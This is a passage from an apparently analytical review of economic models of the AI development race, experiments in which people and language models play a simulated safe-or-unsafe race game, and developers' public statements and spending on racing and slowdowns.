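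A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it gains nothing from a rival's success. Enmity is therefore the gap between first and second prize. If there is a disaster, every team gets zero, whoever caused it, according to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model.

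The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. With n teams, the safety levels are as follows, with 1 as the upper limit in each case:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, all choose s = μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)).
- If everyone knows everything, the winner chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

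The third formula follows from the second team's choice. That team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's safety, s, which would give it a payoff slightly less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It lets the leader win as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. A leader that is far ahead can therefore be perfectly safe and still win, while one that is almost tied has to cut its safety nearly to zero.

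The table applies these formulas with μ = 1 and gives the average probability of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams and greater enmity both raise the danger in this model, with exceptions when enmity is very low and teams know only their own capability. At an enmity of e = 0.05, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 37 to 31 per cent, because the best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions.

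In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble, and a leader that doesn't know a rival is close has no special reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find a more mixed effect. Countries that learn about their rivals' capabilities may discover that they are far apart, which makes the race safer, or that they are close, which makes it more dangerous. They also find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a large chance of winning.

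At full enmity, a team in the model gets zero from a disaster and also zero from a rival's safe victory, so it would rather take a 1 per cent chance of winning safely than let a careful rival win. This recklessness is implausible, because the head of an AI company would presumably rather lose to a competitor than die in a catastrophe.

In a winner-take-all race, sharing the prize would make teams more cautious, but shrinking it would not. Sharing narrows the gap between winning and losing. If the winner got 50 instead of 100 and everyone else still got nothing, a team would have half as much to gain from winning and half as much to lose from a disaster, so it would choose the same safety level. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. In this model, the promise would make a winner-take-all race safer only if the losing teams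 valued what the money paid for.

### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which firms share a fixed pool of resources, such as chips or researchers. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When more firms share the same pool, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

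In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical threshold. Above that threshold, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it first, but has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 60. With two equal firms, each expects a payoff of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60 = 6. With three, each expects 20 − 24 = −4, so all three would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that withdraws while the other two continue still faces the expected loss of 24 and gives up its expected gain of 20. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

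The example keeps the risk of disaster fixed at 40 per cent. If each additional firm also raised the risk, as in the full model, a firm's expected value would fall faster as more firms joined the race.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on its danger depends on the number of firms. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, each has a prize worth protecting, and extra resources can let them spend more on safety as well as speed. Above that number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on chips could therefore make a crowded race safer but a race between two firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety first might also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

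*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that greater danger can make firms or countries rush rather than slow down, in a model where the winner gets nearly everything. It calls the conditions in which they rush to deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and this region grows as the catastrophic risk rises. A follower expects ruin anyway, so it prefers a slim chance of surviving as the leader. Similarly, in the three-firm example, raising the probability of disaster from 40 to 60 per cent makes everyone's prospects much worse, but a firm still gains 13 by staying in the race.

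In the model, sharing the prize weakens this incentive by making it less important to deploy first, and legal liability weakens it by making unsafe deployment more expensive. Checking what others are doing slows the race during development but can destabilise it near the end, when one side may be about to pull decisively ahead. In a RAND model, states deciding whether to accelerate towards AGI also weigh the benefits of being first against risks that would affect them all.

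Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Polborn (2025) found that extra players reduce recklessness, in a model where the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. The opening contest suggests one reason they disagree. With a prize of 100, two firms spend 25 each and five firms spend 16 each, so total spending rises from 50 to 80. Adding firms could therefore make the race safer if the danger comes from how much each firm hurries, but it makes the race more dangerous if the danger comes from the industry's total effort.

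Competition can also make firms wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience, and then too few firms enter. This second effect presumably requires accidents that the rest of the industry can survive, because a firm gains nothing from watching a rival make a mistake that destroys them all.

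### How fast three developers would go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies these incentives in a model of a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do.

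The hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet, rises with capability and falls as safety researchers learn more. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the value of all three developers. Going slower helps because it gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new level of capability. If they learned nothing in the extra months, going slower would only prolong the danger, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

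In Gan's main example, finishing one month earlier is worth 2.75 per cent of a developer's expected value: 0.25 per cent because money is worth more when it arrives sooner, and 2.5 per cent because a head start improves the developer's odds of winning the prize. Suppose the total hazard would fall by 6 percentage points if all three developers took another month. A developer that slowed down alone would cut the hazard by only a third of that, or 2 points, which is too little to make up for the lost month, so it would not slow down.

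A developer therefore accepts another month only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the total hazard by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. Gan calls this the hurdle. With N developers it equals

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), κ is the strength of the contest (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (0.5). A common rule would delay everyone equally, so nobody's odds of winning would change and the whole cut in hazard would count. The hurdle would then be just r, or 0.25 points.

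With these values, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The winner gets four times as much as each loser, so the market is winner-take-most rather than winner-take-all.

The three racing developers put half their computing power into capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them collectively, the period takes 69 months and the probability is 6 per cent.

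That rule would allow only 0.06 per cent of computing power for capability research. But computing power would double every six months, so after 69 months the developers would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start, and 0.06 per cent of that is more than their original total. A rule that could delay the end by no more than a year would do much less. Research would take 7.7 per cent of computing power, the period would last 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

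Gan also changes the size of the prize while keeping the strength of the contest the same. The second column follows from Gan's definition of π.

| Prize's share of industry value | Winner's payoff relative to a loser's | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 times | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 4 times | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 10 times | 95% | 81% |

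Developers that expect the winner to get twice as much as a loser are far more cautious than those that expect four times as much. Raising the expected ratio from four to ten increases the risk only a little more, because the developers run out of computing power to move into research. Most of the risk from believing in a single winner can therefore appear well before anyone expects the loser to get nothing.

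At 95 per cent, the developers have stopped serving customers. They can do this in the model because Gan leaves out customer revenue. Real developers need that revenue, or the investment it attracts, to pay for their chips, so they would probably stop well short of 95 per cent.

### How much of the result Gan assumed

Gan inferred the strength of the contest, κ, rather than measuring it. The calculation assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then finds the value of κ that would make them do so. At that share, another month's delay would cut the hazard by about 8.3 points. Discounting and the fact that each developer counts only its own third of the hazard give a hurdle of 0.75 points, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5.

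The calculation would attribute developers' speed to the commercial prize even if they were hurrying for another reason, such as to beat China or to show investors faster growth. Gan acknowledges that the assumed racing speed largely determines the contest's share of the hurdle.

Gan's main result about the prize is therefore partly built into the model. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement from a common rule. But that share depends on the order of the changes. If each developer first took into account all the hazard from its own research, the probability would fall to 33 per cent, and making the prize independent of speed afterwards would account for only 39 per cent of the improvement. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent.

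The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent. If that probability were below about 12 per cent, developers would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a contest, because waiting would reduce the hazard too little to justify the delay.

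Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent. The researchers were not asked about a full-speed takeoff, and would probably have given higher probabilities if they had been. Still, a developer's belief that the danger is small is enough to explain its speed, even if it doesn't expect a single winner.

### Publication, pledges and the White House Accord

Open publication removes the contest in Gan's model. If every developer published its findings on capability immediately, all three would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also bring forward everyone's arrival and add to everyone's hazard in the same proportion. A developer deciding whether to speed up would then face the same choice as the whole industry, and would choose the slow pace of the common rule.

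Published research normally speeds up everyone who reads it, but in the model, publication also removes the reason to spend so much on research. This result requires complete and immediate publication. A developer that published three months late would have a three-month head start, and one that kept its best ideas private could still try to win. Gan also points out that foreign rivals could use the published findings.

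If one developer alone cut its research to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement from a rule that bound all three. The University of Chicago describes a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, in which competitors slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model with three developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is more than three times the value that each developer keeps whether or not it wins, and by speeding up if it is less. In the main example the prize is exactly three times that value, so a small slowdown would not change what the rivals do.

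Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each developer would gain as much from speeding up as before, and in the model the race does not slow.

Audits could still reduce the danger. If they led every developer to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Developers would offset part of the benefit by raising capability research to 75 per cent, since greater safety makes speed less risky. The same safety effort under a common rule would cut the probability to 4 per cent. These figures depend on the assumed danger and strength of the contest, and Gan did not model how well the audits would work.

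### Pacing when nobody wins outright

Fudenberg and Koh model a race without a final prize. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), which determines how fast its capabilities grow. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger while the more capable AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that threshold, both firms face a hazard λ of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

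In one model, a firm's profit is proportional to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Profit rises with the firm's own progress and falls with its rival's, but neither firm ever wins outright. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose time is in years, α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10 per cent a year until a disaster. If both pace themselves to match safety research, profits grow by about 5 per cent a year without any danger. With a constant hazard, joint pacing is at least as good for them as joint racing if

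λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

which is 0.05 here, or roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster a year. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 and firms discount future profits at 20 per cent a year. Pacing is then worth about 6.7 times a firm's current annual profit and racing only 5 times.

Even so, the firms may race. When both slow down, each loses some growth but also gains because its rival has slowed. A leader that slows down alone gives up the full benefit of its own progress, at a rate of (1 − g)α, or 0.15 a year. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches 0.15, three times the level at which the firms would do better to slow down together.

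The two cut-offs create three ranges. Below 0.05, only racing is an equilibrium. Between 0.05 and 0.15, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 0.15, the pacing strategy is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. These ranges apply to strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions, but firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks the pattern.

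Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cut-offs fall to 0.02 and 0.06. Raising the importance of being ahead lowers only the lower cut-off. If β rises from 0.2 to 0.29, so that a rival's progress cancels nearly all the benefit of a firm's own, the lower cut-off falls to 0.005 and the upper one stays at 0.15. Together, the two firms then gain almost nothing from racing, as in the contest where each spends 25, but each may still race because the other does.

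If capabilities are already beyond the safety threshold, pacing begins with a pause, during which profits stop growing and the danger continues. With a hazard of 0.1 and the same discount rate, two tied firms prefer pausing to racing only if safety research will catch up within about 2.3 years. They would keep racing if it looked likely to take ten years, even if both understood the danger.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that starts ahead also has to give up its lead, because the follower keeps racing until it catches up. The leader accepts this because both firms can then pace safely. It would have much more to lose by waiting if it expected self-improving AI to make its lead permanent, but this model does not include that possibility.

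### Hidden capabilities

Pacing becomes harder when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, L, between building a model and deploying it, and a rival learns about the model only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly starts racing can gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it cannot undo the lead.

The firms can tolerate a longer delay when the danger is greater. In the same example, joint pacing fails with any delay if the hazard is below 0.05. At a hazard of 0.06, just above the minimum for pacing, it survives a delay of up to about eight months, and at 0.1 it survives up to about four years. From 0.15 upwards, it can survive any delay.

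An evaluator inside each company could shorten the delay before rivals learn of a secret sprint by reporting on models before they are deployed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest this role for the testing organisation METR. A firm would gain little by starting a secret sprint if it knew its rival would find out within a month.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, information about rivals tends to make the race more dangerous. Its teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react afterwards, so a team that learns it has a close rival can only cut its safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are less likely to cheat because rivals can respond to what they see. Real developers can respond too, but perhaps not quickly enough near the end of a race. If the last few months could decide the winner, a firm that learned of a rival's breakthrough a month later might have no time to catch up.

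### The prize and the cost of disaster

The models differ in what they offer a firm for losing safely and in what a disaster would cost it.

| Model | What firms get without a disaster | What a disaster does |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | The winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e | Leaves every team with zero |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The first firm gets a very large reward | Harms every firm, including any that withdrew |
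| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | The winner gets nearly everything | Harms everyone, so waiting offers little protection |
| Gan | The winner gets a prize, and every developer keeps some value | Wipes out every developer's value |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms earn profits that depend on relative capability | Ends both firms' profits |

Greater danger makes firms more cautious when they have something to protect and their own restraint can reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader has profits to lose, and slowing down keeps both firms safe for a while. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a firm that waits can expect ruin anyway. Telling developers that AI is more dangerous than they thought could therefore slow them down or speed them up, depending on whether each believes its own restraint would make a difference.

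No firm in these models counts the full harm to people outside the industry. Even Gan's common rule maximises only the developers' joint value. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took wider losses into account. A developer whose leaders feared for their own families might be more cautious than any firm in the table, unless those leaders also believed that a less careful rival would win if their firm slowed down.

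The models also treat the prize as fixed, though investors can change it by owning parts of several developers. In the opening contest, an investor who owns a fifth of each firm gets 20 whichever firm wins and bears a fifth of both firms' spending, so the investor would prefer that both spend as little as possible. Amazon and Microsoft have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, but not equally. A developer's managers may also still care strongly about winning.

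## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

In most models of racing, each developer works out its best move and makes it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to run a company in a technological race.

In every round, each player chooses safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average race has nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end gets a prize of 100 points, and tied players get 50 each.

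Players also earn a few points in each round. If both play safe, each gets 1, and if both play unsafe, each gets 2. If one plays safe and the other unsafe, the safe player gets 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4. In every round, a player earns more points by playing unsafe, whatever the rival does.

At the end of the race, a winner who chose unsafe risks a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. A winner who always chose unsafe faces the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group, and one who chose unsafe a third of the time faces a third of that. Tied players face the same kind of risk, but a loser faces none and keeps its few points however often it chose unsafe.

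Over nine rounds, two players who always choose safe expect 59 points each. Two who always choose unsafe expect 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 if it is 60 per cent, and 7 if it is 90 per cent. At the two higher risk levels, both would do better if both chose safe, but each is tempted to choose unsafe to get half a step ahead.

### Why a trailing player gambles

Suppose the maximum risk is 60 per cent and both players know that the fifth round is the last, although real participants never knew which round would be the last. The leader, who has chosen unsafe once, is on 4.5 steps, and the follower, who has always chosen safe, is on 4. The table shows the points each player can expect from the whole race.

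| Follower's choice | Leader's choice | Result | Follower expects | Leader expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Leader wins | 4.6 | 93.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Tie | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Safe | Unsafe | Leader wins | 4.2 | 81.9 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Leader wins | 5.6 | 81.6 |

Whatever the leader does, the follower does better by choosing unsafe. If the leader chooses safe, the follower catches up and gets half the prize, with only a 12 per cent risk of a setback (one unsafe choice in five, times 60 per cent). If the leader also chooses unsafe, the follower loses anyway and the risk never applies. The leader would rather choose safe if it could trust the follower to do the same. Since it can't, it should also choose unsafe.

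Raising the maximum risk to 90 per cent hardly changes the follower's decision. Its expected points from a tie fall from 49.3 to 45.9, still about ten times what it gets by playing safe.

Over a whole race, though, a high risk can make losing attractive. If the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival always chooses unsafe, a player who does the same expects about 7 points. A player who chooses safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards stays half a step behind and expects about 17, because only the rival can suffer a setback.

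### What people chose

After the first round, the 97 participants in the analysis who faced a maximum risk of 10 per cent chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time. The rate was 56 per cent both for the 105 who faced a maximum risk of 60 per cent and for the 136 who faced 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, in a plan registered before the experiment, that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but the data did not support this. The data also did not support their expectation that choices would depend on people's taste for risk, which they measured with a set of gambles before the race.

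The higher rate in the 10 per cent group is hard to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two groups. Once they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In the statistical analysis, a player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe after the rival chose safe would have about a 70 per cent chance after the rival chose unsafe. This correlation may not mean that people copy their rivals, because both players' choices also depend on everything that happened earlier in the race. If people do copy their rivals, restraint can spread as well as recklessness, and pacing by one developer might encourage pacing by another.

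The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 34 per cent when both players had just chosen safe, a barely significant effect. Leaving out each player's first-round choice cut the figure to 27 per cent, which was not significant. After making an unsafe move themselves, players were more likely to choose unsafe again the further ahead they were. All these analyses were exploratory.

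The results are hard to interpret partly because a player's position depends entirely on past choices. The only way to get ahead is to choose unsafe more often than the rival, so cautious people tend to end up behind. This could hide a real tendency to gamble when trailing. It also makes comparisons of winners and losers almost meaningless. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalysed the data and found that winners chose unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, but the rules guarantee a difference in that direction. Over nine rounds, 16 points is between one and two extra unsafe choices, so the average race was close.

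Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. When payoffs strongly influenced which strategies spread, almost everyone chose the unsafe option at a maximum risk of 10 or 60 per cent, and almost nobody did at 90 per cent. Real participants did not switch in this way, and the simulation came close to their behaviour only when payoffs had little influence.

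### Whether laggards push harder or give up

A follower in the AI race game loses nothing by speeding up unless it ties or wins, whereas a follower in a patent race has to spend money to catch up and can save that money by giving up.

*Racing with uncertainty* (2001), by the economist Daniel Zizzo, tested Harris and Vickers's patent-race model, in which the leader invests more than the follower. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widened. Followers gave up less readily than the model predicted, but they did not clearly try harder than leaders.

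A newer experiment fits the theory better. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had pairs of players choose no, low or high research effort in each round until one reached a target. If both invested, each also gained one point of knowledge from the other. In theory, a follower two or more points behind should stop investing, and the leader should then continue at low effort. Tied players invested most, leaders less and followers least. Players also invested more after rounds in which they learned from each other, so imitation may keep a race going.

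Followers may also consider what catching up is worth. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) varied how much tied firms earned. Suppose a leader earns 10, a follower earns nothing, and tied firms earn 5 each. Breaking the tie is worth 5, and so is catching up. If fiercer competition cuts the earnings of tied firms to 1, breaking the tie is worth 9 but catching up is worth only 1. As this reasoning suggests, fiercer competition led participants to spend more on research when tied and less when behind, especially when the race was short.

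An AI developer that is behind can skip safety tests, which saves money immediately, or buy more chips, which is expensive. The patent-race experiments are mainly relevant to buying chips. They give the developer some reason to stop spending if it expects a price war as soon as it catches up.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues ran seven AI models through the two-player race, with each model playing against itself, and compared their first five rounds with those of 340 people. People chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 per cent for the three Gemini models.

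The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table shows unsafe choices by five of the models over the whole race, and by people after the first round.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
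| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 distinguished most sharply between low and high risk, choosing unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. This policy earns more points for two players who always make the same choice, since always choosing unsafe earns them 61 points instead of 59 at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, but only 7 at 90 per cent. Its low average rate of unsafe choices therefore doesn't show that it would be cautious in a race where unsafe choices earned more points.

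People's play varied much more than any single model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the histories of play into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's histories fell into three. Some of this difference is expected, because 60 histories from one model given the same instructions are more like one person playing repeatedly than like 60 different people.

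Instructions had a large effect. In a separate experiment, Pham and colleagues told models that the company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious attitude to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer that let an AI agent make decisions in a race could therefore make the same model cautious or reckless by changing a sentence in its instructions.

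It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. Larger models would probably do better, but correct answers about the rules would not show that they were playing strategically.

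GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16 per cent of the time in races with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of extra competitors.

GPT-5-nano seemed to take more risks when it was behind, choosing the unsafe option 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent of the time in the lead. With the boldest instructions, it chose the unsafe option more often in the lead (63 per cent) than in last place (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal happened because players that choose the unsafe option more often are more likely to be leading.

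### What the games leave out

A setback in the AI race game hurts only the player who suffers it. If a setback could destroy both companies, gambling could leave a follower worse off even if it already expected to lose the race, and a reckless player would endanger a careful rival.

The stakes were also tiny, with a prize worth £2 on top of £2 for taking part. Participants saw their exact risk on the screen, while a developer has to guess how dangerous its next model is. Participants also decided alone, with two minutes for each choice. The head of an AI company may have a board that can block a risky release, investors who want it sooner, and regulators who can impose fines. These pressures could make a company more or less cautious than the participants, so the 56 per cent rate is no guide to how often developers would cut corners.

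### Changing the loser's share

In both AI race experiments, the loser got nothing in every two-player race with a single winner. The experiments show how people and models behave when the winner takes the whole prize, but because neither varied the loser's share, they don't show whether players would be more careful if the loser got some of it.

Suppose that in the worked example the winner got 60 and the loser 40, and the leader played safe in the last round. The follower would expect 44.6 points by letting the leader win and 49.3 by gambling. The gain from gambling would fall from about 45 points to about 5, and it would disappear if the loser's share were 45 or more. Researchers could test this by running the same race with both prize splits and randomly assigning participants to one of them.

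The closest evidence comes from contests that are not about AI. In a review of earlier experiments, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take greater risks when a contest is closer to winner-take-all. In *Grind or Gamble?*, Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016) let participants pay to raise their average performance or to make it more variable, much as a firm might choose between steady improvements and a long shot. They compared several ways of dividing the prizes and found that giving everything to the winner had many disadvantages. A scheme with three levels of prize gave the researchers some control over both kinds of spending.

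Other features of a contest also affect how much risk people take. In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) varied whether there were two or eight players, and whether the best performer always won or just had better odds of winning. People were especially prone to take risks when there were eight players and the best performer always won. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) found that people took less risk when there were fewer contestants, or when they were not told what the previous winner had chosen. When they were told, they tended to follow the winner's example.

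These contests make it plausible that a larger gap between winning and losing would lead AI developers to take more risks. But participants risked only their own results, so the experiments can't show how much danger people would impose on others to win the same prize.

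## What developers have said and done about racing

In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI explained that it feared the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

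OpenAI's founders had the same worry in private. In a 2017 email made public in Elon Musk's later lawsuit against the company, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship. He shared Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, might create one. Neither Sutskever nor Musk was trying to impress the public or use the other's fears to raise money, so the email is better evidence of belief than most of what developers have said since.

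In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the Charter's promise to step aside, along with a cap on shareholders' returns meant to remove the incentive to chase unlimited profit. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 left out the promise, although the Charter was still on the company's website in June.

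Also in April, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was for nobody to have the ring. He evidently still thought one holder could dominate, but he now proposed to prevent this by sharing the technology widely, which OpenAI can do without competing any less.

### What developers told investors, governments and the public

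Anthropic made the clearest prediction of a lasting lead. According to a pitch document that TechCrunch reported in April 2023, it told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Even this prediction referred to "companies" in the plural, which implies a small group of winners.

The prediction has not held up well so far. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in November 2026 that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

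Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for selling shares to the public, on 26 October, telling investors that the decisive step is still to come. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

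A start-up pitching private investors has reason to exaggerate how permanent a victory would be, while a company selling shares to the public has reason to exaggerate its risks. Such a company can be sued over a danger it failed to mention, so its prospectus lists every danger its lawyers can think of. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A warning in a prospectus that the company could fall behind is therefore weaker evidence of what the company believes than the same words in an internal memo.

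Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic also reportedly planned to tell investors its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's annual output. This figure fits the idea that AI firms may compete for the entire economy, but it doesn't show how many firms Anthropic expects to share the market.

When developers talk to governments, they talk more about which country will win. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies, must set the rules. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers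 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the danger, and that the United States could keep its lead during a coordinated slowdown. These claims are hard to reconcile with his later estimate that the lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A slowdown of a year or two would use up that lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too. They might, if they depend on copying American models or if export controls keep them short of chips. Amodei's plan includes export controls and talks with China.

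Other chief executives responded to the essay within days. Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, Musk posted "Dario is right", and Hassabis endorsed the essay, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need a joint slowdown and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety.

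Endorsing a pause can mean little in practice. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months, but he founded xAI the same month, and no developer paused.

### What the spending shows

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at its August 2026 rate. Those commitments include at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

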